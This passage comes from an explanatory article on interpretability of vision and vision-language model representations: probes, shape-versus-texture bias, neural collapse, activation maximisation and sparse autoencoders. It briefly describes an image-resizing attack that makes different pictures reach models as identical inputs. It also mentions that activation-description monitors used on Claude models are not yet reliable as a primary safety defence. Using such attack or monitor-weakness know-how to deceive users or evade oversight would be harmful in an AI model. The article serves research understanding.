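Of the 20 resizing configurations examined, 17 allowed such pairs, and all 17 had whole-number ratios. Cancelling patterns also exist at other ratios, but they can require changes far larger than a pixel allows. At a ratio of 1.5, for example, a bicubic filter requires some values above 5 billion, while a pixel can change by at most 255. AliasForge made 45 pairs for three models, and all 45 produced identical inputs, while none of the 147 controls did.

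The paper is mainly concerned with verifiers, models that judge whether a proposed reasoning step fits the picture. If a verifier accepts a step with probability $p$ for one picture, it must accept it with the same probability for the other, because it receives the same input. The step is correct for only one of them, so the average accuracy is

$$\tfrac12\big(p + (1-p)\big) = \tfrac12.$$

If two pictures had identical vectors, no verifier given only those vectors could do better than chance at telling the pictures apart, however long it reasoned or however often it was prompted to look again. This can't be proved for CLIP-blind pairs, because their vectors are close but not equal.

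The collision occurs before any learned weights are applied, so it isn't evidence about what networks learn to represent. It also doesn't measure how often resizing causes errors in practice. Natural pictures are rarely an exact multiple of the expected size, and the construction doesn't work when a model takes pictures at their original resolution. Even after resizing 200 benchmark pictures to a suitable size, AliasForge could make only 48 pairs from them, and the marks were clearly legible in just 8.

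### Lost in the encoder, or only in its summary

Tong and colleagues concluded that CLIP was a bottleneck for the language models that used it. Across the nine kinds of difference, CLIP's scores correlated at 0.87 with those of LLaVA-1.5 and at 0.71 with those of InstructBLIP, another model built on CLIP. Each correlation rests on only nine points, and some kinds of difference may be harder for any system. Tong and colleagues also interleaved DINOv2's patch vectors with CLIP's and trained LLaVA-1.5 on both, which raised its MMVP score from 24.7% to 31.3%. CLIP's features were therefore probably part of the problem, but clearly not all of it.

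Li and colleagues object that the search for CLIP-blind pairs compared only summary vectors, while LLaVA takes the patch vectors as input. They compared CLIP with language models that use the same encoder with its weights frozen. On MMVP questions rewritten as captions, CLIP matched 14.0% of pairs correctly, LLaVA-1.5 matched 36.0%, and LLaMA-3-V matched 50.0%. Since the encoder was the same, the information that made the difference must have been in its output.

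The gap was much wider on What'sUp, a benchmark of pictures that differ only in how two objects are placed. These are the results for one set of left-right pairs, where guessing scores 25%:

| Model | Pairs right |
|---|---|
| CLIP | 1.9% |
| CLIP, trained further on LLaVA-1.5's data | 1.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 93.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5, retrained with a cheaper method | 68.9% |
| The same, with only the summary vector as input | 8.7% |
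| LLaVA-1.5, converted to output one vector per picture | 95.1% |
| The same, without the question in the prompt | 0.0% |

The language model evidently can't tell left from right using the summary vector, but it can using the patch vectors. For the last two rows, Li and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 to turn a picture into a single vector and compared that vector with captions by cosine similarity, as CLIP does. This worked almost perfectly when the prompt included the question and failed completely when it didn't. A single vector can therefore distinguish left from right if the network is given the question, but a general-purpose vector may leave the distinction out or give it too little weight.

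Here again, the content can be recovered from CLIP's patch vectors, but distances between its summary vectors hardly reflect it. Even LLaMA-3-V failed on half of the MMVP pairs, and these comparisons can't show where the missing details were lost, so the encoder may still be partly responsible.

### Language models that don't use what they receive

*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared vision-language models with a direct readout of their encoders on six visual tasks. In one task, the model must pick which of four points in a picture corresponds to a marked point in another. The encoders had the information needed for such tasks, yet the full models often performed at chance.

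Fu and colleagues then looked for the cause. Readouts from the language model's later layers were about as accurate as those from the encoder, which suggests that the information didn't fade on its way through the language model. Optimising the prompt narrowed the gap somewhat but didn't close it. The models' multiple-choice answers also resembled those they gave without seeing a picture. The researchers conclude that the main bottleneck is the language model's ability to interpret visual representations.

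Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, tested three models on twelve benchmarks. The evidence needed for the correct answer was readable in the middle layers but had little effect on the output until the last ones. When they swapped internal states between inputs, only late states could change the answer. This isn't a failure in itself, since the answer has to be determined at some layer. But when they progressively blurred the pictures, a substantial share of answers never changed and still counted as correct. High accuracy on these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that a model uses visual detail.

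*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) examines 83 cases in which changing the picture barely affected Qwen3-VL's output. It also reports that simple classifiers on the encoders of six models told changed pictures from unchanged ones with 72 to 79% accuracy, while the models' answers rarely changed. The classifiers' accuracy was 66 to 71 percentage points higher than the rate at which answers changed. This difference overstates the gap, because the classifiers would score 50% by guessing, whereas a model that ignores the picture would never change its answer. Detecting that a picture has changed is also easier than recovering the fact needed to answer a question.

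Interventions are stronger evidence, because they test whether a model can do better with information it already has. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu et al., 2026) used attention in a model's deeper layers to find the parts of the picture relevant to a question, then highlighted them by masking. Without further training, this consistently improved accuracy for models from the LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL families.

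The language model can also add to what the encoder supplies. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) measured how well image vectors could be used to outline objects. Performance rose gradually through the first two-thirds of the language model, exceeding that of the vectors the model had received, and then fell steeply. The fall may be harmless if the model has already passed on the information needed for the answer. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025), Takishita, Gala and colleagues restricted how visual vectors could draw on their context in three CLIP-based models and found that the language model largely made up for the loss.

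## Training a probe to read properties out of the representation

Probes were the readouts that revealed unused information inside vision-language models. A probe tests whether one property at a time, such as an object's shape or viewing angle, can be recovered from the representation. Unlike a decoder, it doesn't have to reconstruct the rest of the image, but someone has to choose the property in advance and label examples of it.

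### Fitting and testing a probe

A typical experiment has four steps:

1. Freeze the network's weights.
2. Run labelled images through the network and store $R(x)$ for each.
3. Fit a linear classifier that predicts the label from the stored vectors.
4. Measure its accuracy on images it hasn't seen, and compare this with guessing.

For a property with several possible values, the probe gives value $k$ the probability

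$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{e^{a_k^\top R(x) + c_k}}{\sum_j e^{a_j^\top R(x) + c_j}},$$

and training adjusts only the weights $a_k$ and constants $c_k$.

High probe accuracy doesn't show that the network computed the property, because a powerful enough probe with enough examples could learn to read it directly from the pixels. A linear probe therefore measures how easy the property is to read from the representation.

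Low accuracy may only mean that the probe is too simple. Suppose a representation consists of two numbers, each either 1 or -1, and the property is whether they have the same sign. The representation determines the property, but a linear probe can get at most three of the four combinations right, while a probe with a hidden layer can get all four.

### Control tasks

More powerful probes create the opposite problem, because they may learn the task themselves instead of reading the property out of the representation. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, paired each real task with a meaningless one. They trained probes to predict a word's part of speech, from 45 options, using the vectors that the language model ELMo produces for each word in a sentence. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag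 and used that tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn this task only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. They define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

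The large hidden layer adds 0.1 points of accuracy on the real task and more than 20 on the meaningless one. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks better. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Some of the first layer's advantage in accuracy may come from making the word itself easier to identify.

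Pictures don't recur the way words do, so a comparable control for images might give each individual object a random label and test the probe on new photographs of the same objects. Shuffling the labels of whole inputs is a weaker check. *Refit the Probe* (2026) did this with sequences of symbols. The control probes stayed at the baseline, which was 50% on one task, while the real probes reached at least 99.97%. This is good evidence against a flaw in the test, but one sequence's random label doesn't help predict another's, so even a probe that could memorise many labels would tend to score at the baseline.

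Low selectivity on a control task is inconclusive, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* also treats it that way. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reads out parts of speech by prompting the language model, and scored 74.48% on the control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real one. By selectivity it would be the worst probe in the comparison, but another test in the same paper suggested the opposite. The control score is probably high because each random tag depends on the word, and the representation encodes the word.

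*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the representations. In one version, the labels are sent in blocks, and the probe trains on the blocks already sent. Each new label then takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability the probe gave it. A property that is easy to read takes few bits because the probe predicts it well after a few examples.

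### When shape and texture disagree

Probes are most useful when a network's decisions seem to ignore something obvious, and the best-known example is shape. In ordinary photographs, a cat's outline and its fur both indicate a cat, so Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They used style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface patterns of another, and chose source pictures that all four networks in the study classified correctly. People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories, with instructions that favoured neither shape nor texture.

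When people chose one of the two matching categories, they chose the shape category 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50 did so 22.1% of the time, VGG-16 17.2%, GoogLeNet 31.2% and AlexNet 42.9%. Training on stylised images raised ResNet-50's rate to 81%, so the architecture can support decisions based on shape.

Classifying ImageNet pictures may not require much use of shape. Geirhos and colleagues also report on BagNets, which can only combine evidence from small patches. A BagNet using patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the correct class among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet pictures.

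### Reading out shape that the decision doesn't follow

A network could label a cat-shaped picture with elephant texture as an elephant because its representation contains no information about the cat's shape, or because its classifier gives that information too little weight. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) separated these possibilities by training linear probes on frozen networks to predict either the shape or the texture of such pictures. The test pictures came from source images not used to train the probes, so the probes couldn't succeed by memorizing a particular cat.

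Their measurements on ResNet-50 cover all three claims about content:

| Measurement on conflicting pictures | Matches shape | Matches texture |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the last 7-by-7 grid | 66.2% | 80.9% |
| The network's own decision | 16.3% | 41.1% |
| Nearest neighbours in the penultimate layer | 4.3% | 60.5% |

Guessing would score 6.25% on the first two rows. The last row, which comes from a slightly different version of ResNet-50, gives the label chosen for each picture from its five nearest neighbours, excluding pictures made from the same source image. The neighbours usually matched the picture's texture, but they matched its shape about as rarely as randomly chosen pictures would. Shape is therefore fairly easy to recover from the representation, even though the distances between pictures and the network's decisions depend little on it.

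The first two rows aren't perfectly comparable, because the probe was trained on conflicting pictures and the network's own classifier wasn't. The grid also has 49 times as many numbers as $R(x)$. Shape accuracy fell after the network averaged over the grid's cells, so 66.2% overstates what a linear probe recovers from $R(x)$. In AlexNet, probes on the last convolutional layer recovered shape better than texture (77.9% against 65.6%), but shape accuracy fell in the layers after it.

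Hermann and colleagues trace much of the preference for texture to how people prepare the training images. Standard training uses random crops, which often cut off an object's outline but leave much of its surface visible. When they used larger crops, distorted the colours, and added blur and noise, the share of decisions based on shape rose from 19.5% to 62.2%, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

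### Removing a cue instead of setting it against another

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) points out that the style transfer used to make the conflicting pictures carries over colours and pieces of outline along with texture, and spreads the texture over the whole picture, including the background. People in the original experiment also answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

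Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time from 800 ordinary photographs and measured how much accuracy remained. Cutting a photograph into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffling the tiles disrupts global shape, and a 6-by-6 grid disrupts local shape too. A filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges reduces texture. Twenty people did the same task, choosing from category names instead of icons. The table gives accuracy as a share of accuracy on the original photographs.

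| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ViT | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP's vision transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

An ordinary ResNet-50 performs fairly well when texture is reduced, but badly when the parts of an object are scrambled. Modern training removes much of this weakness without changing the architecture, and CLIP comes close to people on every test.

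These results challenge the name "texture bias" more than the original measurements. A network can classify by texture whenever texture and shape conflict, and still classify correctly by shape when texture is removed. Suppose a network scores each class by adding its shape evidence to twice its texture evidence. An ordinary cat, with one unit of each, scores 3 for "cat". Without the texture, "cat" scores 1 and every other class scores 0, so the network still answers "cat". But a cat with an elephant's skin scores 1 for "cat" and 2 for "elephant", so the network answers "elephant".

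The smoothing filter also removes its target less completely than the 6-by-6 shuffle does. By the measures Burgert and colleagues used, smoothing left about half of the texture, while shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape. Shuffling also adds straight edges that were not in the original photograph, which could mislead a network for reasons unrelated to shape.

Vision-language models may not always depend on how parts are arranged, despite CLIP's good result. In *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*, Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026) showed models photographs of objects in which people see a face, such as an electrical outlet, and had the models choose what kind of face it was. LLaVA-1.5 answered "human" for 59.0% of 400 regions that people hadn't read as human. This rate fell to 25.0% when they shuffled each region's tiles and to zero when they replaced each region with a patch of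 its average colour. With the same changes, Qwen2-VL's rate rose from 51.2% to 59.0% and then to 100%.

The wording of the categories also affected the results. With one short description per category, a large CLIP model labeled 43.8% of the regions and 86.8% of the shuffled ones "human". With four descriptions per category, those shares fell to 35.5% and 19.8%. The images and the encoder were the same, so results from a single set of descriptions are weak evidence about what the image vectors contain.

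### Pose and three-dimensional structure

Pose is a harder test than shape for networks trained on class labels, because an object's class is the same from any angle. *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (Mason, Gjølbye and colleagues, 2025) adapted a classic psychological task to test how much information about pose vision transformers retain. Each pair of pictures shows either the same object from two angles, or an object and a rotated mirror image of it. A probe needs information about how the parts are arranged in space to tell these cases apart. The task had seven versions with 20,000 pairs each, and the objects were block figures, strings of text, and realistic tabletops with fruit.

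Mason and colleagues tested a label-trained transformer (called ViT in the study), CLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3, each in three sizes. At every layer, they averaged each picture's patch vectors, and a small network reduced each average to 128 numbers. A classifier then used the differences between the two pictures' numbers to predict whether the second object was a mirror image of the first.

The label-trained transformers did worst. In the other models, accuracy usually peaked in the middle layers and fell towards the end. For the tabletops and the easiest block figures, the signal was gone from most models' final layers but remained in DINOv3's. When the block figures could turn freely, only the largest DINOv3 model did better than guessing, and only around layer 18.

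The probe is nonlinear, and Mason and colleagues report no control task, so the exact accuracies partly reflect the probe. The probe alone can't explain the results, though, because the same method failed at every layer of another transformer, which was trained to reconstruct hidden parts of pictures. That transformer may still encode pose, since averaging the patch vectors may remove information about layout, or the information may be in a form that the probe can't read.

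Training on flipped pictures doesn't by itself erase the difference between an object and its mirror image throughout a network. DINOv2 and DINOv3 train on flipped copies, and their training rewards giving different versions of a picture the same output, but their middle layers still distinguish many objects from their mirror images. This complicates the idea that classifiers lose mirror orientation because they train on flipped pictures.

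Mason and colleagues also plotted the vectors of one block figure as it turned through 360 degrees. In layer 16 of the largest DINO models, the vectors formed a smooth circle along their two main directions of variation, and position on the circle followed the angle of rotation. Layer 3 showed no such pattern. At least in this simple case, distances in the middle layers also follow pose.

### What happens when a class collapses to a point

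Long training on class labels pushes the penultimate layer in the opposite direction. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) studied what happens when training continues after a classifier already gets every training picture right. Write $\mu_c$ for the average representation of class $c$, $\mu$ for the average over all classes, and $C$ for the number of classes. They found four tendencies, which they call neural collapse:

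- The representations of each class's training pictures converge on $\mu_c$.
- The vectors $\mu_c - \mu$ approach equal lengths and equal angles, with a cosine of $-1/(C-1)$ between any two.
- The final classifier's weights for each class line up with $\mu_c - \mu$.
- The classifier's decision becomes the class with the nearest average.

If the collapse were complete, $R(x)$ would contain only the class. Every image of a spaniel would have the same vector, whether the dog was on a lawn or a sofa, so no probe could tell which. With ten classes, the class averages would also be equally far apart, so a cat would be no closer to a dog than to a truck.

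In practice the collapse is only approximate, and a probe can use very small differences. Suppose $R(x) = (k,\; 0.001\,s)$, where $k$ is 1 for dogs and -1 for cats, and $s$ is 1 if the animal is standing and -1 if it is lying down. Two dogs in different postures are 0.002 apart, while a dog and a cat are at least 2 apart. Posture has almost no effect on distance, but a linear probe can multiply the second number by 1,000 and read posture perfectly.

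In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five and trained a network on the merged labels until it converged. By clustering the network's representations within each merged class, they recovered the original ten classes with 93% accuracy on test images, although the network had never received the original labels.

The size of a feature in a representation can also be a poor guide to its role. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to compute several features of an input equally well, and found that features that were simpler or learned earlier tended to account for more of the representation's variance. In *Representation Biases* (2025), Lampinen and colleagues warn that this can distort common ways of analysing representations, including similarity comparisons. It may partly explain why texture dominates among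 ResNet-50's nearest neighbours, since features with more variance have more effect on distances.

### Testing whether the network uses a property

To find out whether the network's decision depends on a property that a probe can read, one has to change the representation. The simplest test removes the direction that the probe reads. If $w$ is that direction, scaled to length 1, the altered representation is

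$$R' = R - (w^\top R)\,w,$$

and the logits change by $-(w^\top R)\,Ww$. If $w$ lies in the null space of $W$, they don't change at all.

For example, suppose the representation is $R = (t, s)$, where $t$ is texture and $s$ is shape, and the network's score is $t$. A probe that reads $s$ recovers shape perfectly, but removing $s$ doesn't change the score.

But a change in the score can be misleading. Texture and shape agree in ordinary photographs, so a probe for shape could learn to read their sum instead. The probe's direction is then $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, and removing it turns $R = (1,1)$ into $(0,0)$. The score drops from 1 to 0 even though the score never depended on shape. Training the probe on pictures in which the two cues disagree, like those of Geirhos and colleagues, prevents this mistake because the probe has to separate them.

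An unchanged output after ablation can also be misleading, because the network may still use the property that the probe reads. *Refit the Probe* has the subtitle "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test", and a small example shows one possible reason for that claim. Suppose the representation holds two copies of the same fact, $R = (d, d)$, where $d$ is 1 if there is a dog and 0 otherwise, and the network answers "dog" whenever the sum exceeds 0.5. A probe may read only the first copy. If that copy is removed when there is a dog, the sum is still 1 and the network still answers "dog", even though its decision depends entirely on $d$. Training a new probe on the altered representation would reveal the problem, because the new probe could read $d$ from the second copy.

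A more direct test of whether the network uses a property is to replace part of the representation with the corresponding part from another picture. If the network uses the property, its answer should change to fit the second picture. Huang and Chang ran this kind of test by swapping tokens between pictures with different numbers of shapes.

Hermann and colleagues compared the probe's accuracy with the network's decisions, without making any such change to the representation. Their result shows that ResNet-50 represents much more information about shape than its decisions reflect when shape and texture indicate different classes. Shape still seems to matter on ordinary photographs, since accuracy dropped when Burgert and colleagues scrambled local shape, and the probe result doesn't contradict this.

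### Translating activations into text

These probes can find only properties that researchers chose in advance. Newer tools for language models are designed to describe an activation vector in words, without a preset list of properties.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together. One, $V$, turns an activation vector $h$ into a passage of text, and the other, $A$, tries to rebuild the vector from the text alone. Training reduces the error

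$$\| h - A(V(h)) \|_2^2.$$

If the description leaves out something that strongly affects the vector, the second model can't rebuild the vector well. The descriptions became more informative during training on three Claude models. Some mentioned user traits, such as occupation, that one could infer from the conversation.

This has the same weakness as reconstructing images. The training doesn't explicitly reward accurate descriptions, so the text can include plausible but false details that don't hurt the reconstruction. The squared error also gives little weight to features with little variance, such as posture in the collapsed example. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore used other methods to check the findings of their case studies.

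A simpler tool, the Jacobian lens, uses one linear map per layer to read out concepts. Researchers compute the map by averaging how strongly later activity responds to small changes in the layer, so they don't need labelled examples. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in a preliminary report in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that groups similar activations, fits a map to each group, and mostly discards the groups with poor readouts. This version was better than the single-map lens at finding the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

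An image classifier produces no text, so applying the first method to $R(x)$ would require a separate language model, which could add further assumptions. Even for language models, the descriptions aren't fully dependable. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes it more important to read their activations directly. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such descriptions, but Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

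## What single coordinates of the representation respond to

Tools that translate activations into text describe a whole vector at once, while an older approach looks for images that make a single number, or coordinate, of the vector large. If $R(x)$ is a list of high-level features, each of ResNet-50's 2,048 coordinates might stand for something a person could name, such as stripes.

### Raising one coordinate

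The simplest way to find out what coordinate $i$ responds to is to run many photographs through the network and look at the ones that give it the highest values. Activation maximisation creates an image instead. It starts from some image $x_0$, which can be a photograph, plain grey or noise, and changes the pixels by gradient steps to solve

$$\max_\delta \; R(x_0+\delta)_i.$$

This search is nearly the same as the one for matched pairs, but it raises one number instead of bringing 2,048 numbers close to a target. Engstrom and colleagues took 200 steps of size 1, with no effective limit on the change to the image.

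The two methods can disagree. We can treat $R(x) = x_1 + 20\,x_3$ from the worked example as a single coordinate, where $x_1$ is a visible dog and $x_3$ a faint pattern. If no photograph contains the pattern, the photographs with the highest values all show dogs, and anyone would call the coordinate a dog detector. Activation maximisation starting from an empty picture reaches the same value with 0.05 of the pattern and almost no dog. More steps make the pattern stronger, and perhaps visible, but it still doesn't look like anything.

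Photographs have the opposite weakness, because they can't separate things that usually occur together. If most sofas in the photographs have a dog on them, most of the top photographs for a coordinate that responds only to sofas will include a dog, whereas activation maximisation would add a sofa without a dog.

### Stripes and red limbs

On a standard ResNet-50, Engstrom and colleagues easily found images that gave a chosen coordinate a high value, but the images tended to look meaningless. Many resembled the starting image, and others contained abstract patterns that were hard to make out.

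On an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the same search produced recognisable features. For a given coordinate, it reached the same concept from different starting images, including noise. Engstrom and colleagues also show the test photographs with the highest values for two randomly chosen coordinates. The same concepts appear in those photographs, so they are not artefacts of the search. Most of the examples come from the network trained on nine broad kinds of animal, but results for the full ImageNet were similar.

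Engstrom and colleagues altered photographs to increase a chosen coordinate, stopping as soon as it was larger than every other one. This added stripes to some photographs and red limbs to others without destroying the rest of the picture. The result is more direct evidence that a coordinate responds to stripes than a successful probe, which could rely on something that merely accompanies stripes in photographs. It doesn't settle whether the network's decision depends on stripes, because that also depends on the weights that the final classifier gives the coordinate. The evidence is again a set of pictures, and the researchers named the features themselves.

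### Whether penalties supply the meaning

Researchers had long made clearer visualisations of standard networks by steering the search towards natural-looking images, as image inversion does. Some shifted or rotated the image at random between steps, and others restricted the search to a smaller set of possible images or smoothed the result. Engstrom and colleagues object that this makes it hard to tell what comes from the network and what comes from the penalty. In the worked example, a heavy penalty on faint patterns would make the search draw a dog. The picture would be a fair guide to how the coordinate behaves on photographs, but it would hide that the coordinate responds 20 times as strongly to the pattern.

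Even with penalties, the images don't always have a clear meaning. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert visualised the coordinates of GoogLeNet's representation layer in 2017, and Engstrom and colleagues quote their conclusion: "Neurons do not seem to correspond to particularly meaningful semantic ideas". (A neuron here is one coordinate of the layer.) Engstrom and colleagues found that random shifts and rotations improved the images from VGG16 somewhat, but these were still much harder to read than those from the adversarially trained network.

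Visualisations can also suggest the wrong meaning. A neuron in a middle layer of GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, which researchers took as evidence that networks mix unrelated concepts. Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped make such examples well known, rejects that reading in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects V shapes, including fox faces and flames, and that round shapes suppress it, according to *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, an article on the Chinese technology site 雷峰网.

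On this account, the old visualisations misled people because ImageNet contains so many cats and dogs. Searching for the highest activation tended to produce whiskers and fur, whatever the neuron mainly detected. Cammarata kept the search close to the activations that real images produce, and also looked at what lowered the neuron's activation most.

### A feature can be a direction

An unreadable coordinate doesn't mean that the representation lacks readable features. Suppose that $d$ measures how much dog a picture contains and $s$ how much sofa, and that

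$$R = (d + s,\;\; d + 2s).$$

Neither coordinate represents a dog or a sofa alone, because each increases with both. But a linear probe can recover $d$ and $s$ perfectly, since $2R_1 - R_2 = d$ and $R_2 - R_1 = s$. Each feature corresponds to a direction in representation space that doesn't line up with either coordinate.

None of the three claims about content requires readable coordinates. If we rotate every representation $R$ by the same matrix $Q$ and replace the classifier's weights $W$ with $WQ^\top$, the logits stay the same, because $WQ^\top QR = WR$. The distances between images and everything a linear probe could recover also stay the same, yet each new coordinate can be a mixture of all the old ones. We still have some reason to expect ResNet-50's own coordinates to be special, because the network sets negative values to zero one coordinate at a time, and a rotation would disrupt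 that step.

A network may also represent more features than it has coordinates, which is called superposition. For example, features for dog, sofa and car can share two coordinates if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When only the dog is present, the readings along the dog, sofa and car directions are 1, $-\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$, so the dog reading is the largest. If all three are present in equal amounts, their contributions cancel and every reading is zero. The arrangement therefore works only if few of the features occur together.

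### Finding directions with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder searches for such directions without labelled examples. It is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation vector $R$ from a few entries in a long list of directions $d_j$:

$$R \approx b + \sum_j f_j\, d_j, \qquad \text{with most } f_j = 0.$$

Here, $b$ is a constant vector and $f_j$ is the strength of feature $j$. Training adjusts the directions and the rule that computes the strengths to reduce the squared error. Without the limit on how many $f_j$ can be active, many different sets of directions would reconstruct the vectors equally well. The method therefore assumes that real features are sparse, and it may split or merge them if they aren't.

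*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to the last layers of six vision transformers. Five of these represent each image patch with 768 numbers. For each of the five, the autoencoder learned 7,680 directions, at most 38 of which could be active for any patch. The autoencoders were trained on patch vectors from ImageNet's training photographs.

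Directions can also combine sensibly. Jensen (2026), in *Playing with Vision Embeddings*, searched for images whose vectors point in a chosen direction in the small version of DINOv3, which summarises a picture in 384 numbers. One direction gave corn kernels and another a triumphal arch, and combining them gave an arch made of corn. The search used crops and other alterations like those in DINOv3's training, which helped in some of the same ways as penalties.

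### How well people understand the features

Earlier studies tested how well people understood what a neuron responds to. As Colin and colleagues describe the test, participants saw images that activated a neuron strongly and images that activated it weakly, then picked which of two new photographs also activated it strongly. Borowski and colleagues introduced this test in 2021. According to their paper's title, natural images explain activations better than the best synthetic visualisations.

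Colin and colleagues found that people can do well on this test without understanding the neuron. They replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the ranking, which contain almost no information about what the neuron detects. Participants still scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, rather than the expected 50%, because they could use the weakly activating images to rule out an answer. In an earlier study, participants had scored 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for the transformer. Measured from the new baselines, the transformer's score is higher, at about 26 points compared with 23 for ResNet-50.

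Their own tests have no wrong answers to eliminate. They picked 559 ImageNet photographs and, for each one, the three features that mattered most to a linear classifier's prediction. This gave between 500 and 1,300 different features per network. Participants saw a synthetic visualisation of a feature and nine photographs that activated it strongly, with heatmaps showing where. They then did one of two tasks:

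- Click on the place in a new photograph where the feature should be active. A click at a spot with average activation scores 50, and a click at the most active spot scores 100.
- Describe the feature in words and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. CLIP measured how well the description fitted the strongly activating image regions (plausibility, with a chance level of 0.19), and a language model measured how similar different people's descriptions were (agreement).

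The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people:

| Network | Clicks | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-trained ViT, small | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| Label-trained ViT, base | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

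People understood something about the features of every network. They did best with the transformer trained on labels, which was the same size as the four newer models. They were most confident about DINOv2's features but worst at locating them, so a feature should not be trusted just because it seems obvious.

The comparison may favour the label-trained networks. Colin and colleagues chose features for their importance in predicting ImageNet classes, and a network trained on class labels may well have features close to single classes, which are easy to name. The features also come from patch vectors rather than one vector for the whole image, so the results apply only indirectly to $R(x)$.

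Six networks are too few to establish Colin and colleagues' conclusion that interpretability is unrelated to performance, because a correlation across six points has to exceed about 0.8 in magnitude to be statistically significant. Interpretability's correlations with ImageNet accuracy ranged from -0.48 to -0.60, and those with accuracy at outlining objects from -0.54 to -0.77, so better networks could still have less interpretable features. The clearest positive result is that features confined to a small part of the image were easier to understand. The average locality of a network's features had a correlation of 0.91 with its click score and 0.99 with plausibility.

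### The 2026 dispute over neurons

Colin and colleagues used sparse autoencoders because they consider single neurons too mixed to interpret. Cammarata disputes this, including for the last layers of image networks. Researchers who first studied InceptionV1 could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer, consistent with what Olah and colleagues reported in 2017. Cammarata retrained the network with newer architectural features but the same size and training data, and finds 99 to 100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. Versions spanning a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable.

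雷峰网 describes a direct test of superposition in which Cammarata reduced one InceptionV1 layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. Each of the 10 neurons covered a broader but coherent category, not the mix of unrelated features we would expect if networks combine such features when they have too few neurons. One responded to curves and rings in general, replacing ten neurons that had detected curves at particular angles. Cammarata also reports that sparse autoencoders produced features several times broader than the original neurons, which would undermine the main reason for using them. But this layer is far from the end of the network, and simple shapes may be easier to group than whole objects.

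The 99% figure is compatible with Engstrom and colleagues' results on standard networks because the two searches differ. Cammarata's search stays close to the activations of real images, while Engstrom and colleagues' search can follow any pattern that raises the coordinate. In the worked example, the first search would find the dog and the second would find the faint pattern, and both descriptions would be accurate. Readable neurons therefore don't rule out the matched pairs, in which an invisible change gives an image of a dog the representation of a car.

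Whether a claim about the "last layer" applies to the coordinates of $R(x)$ depends on which neurons that layer includes. In the original InceptionV1 it does apply, because averaging the last layer's neurons over the image gives $R(x)$. In newer designs such as ConvNeXt, which 雷峰网 gives as an example of a readable last layer, the neurons inside a block add their output to a running total that the classifier later uses. Those neurons could be readable even if the coordinates of the total are not.

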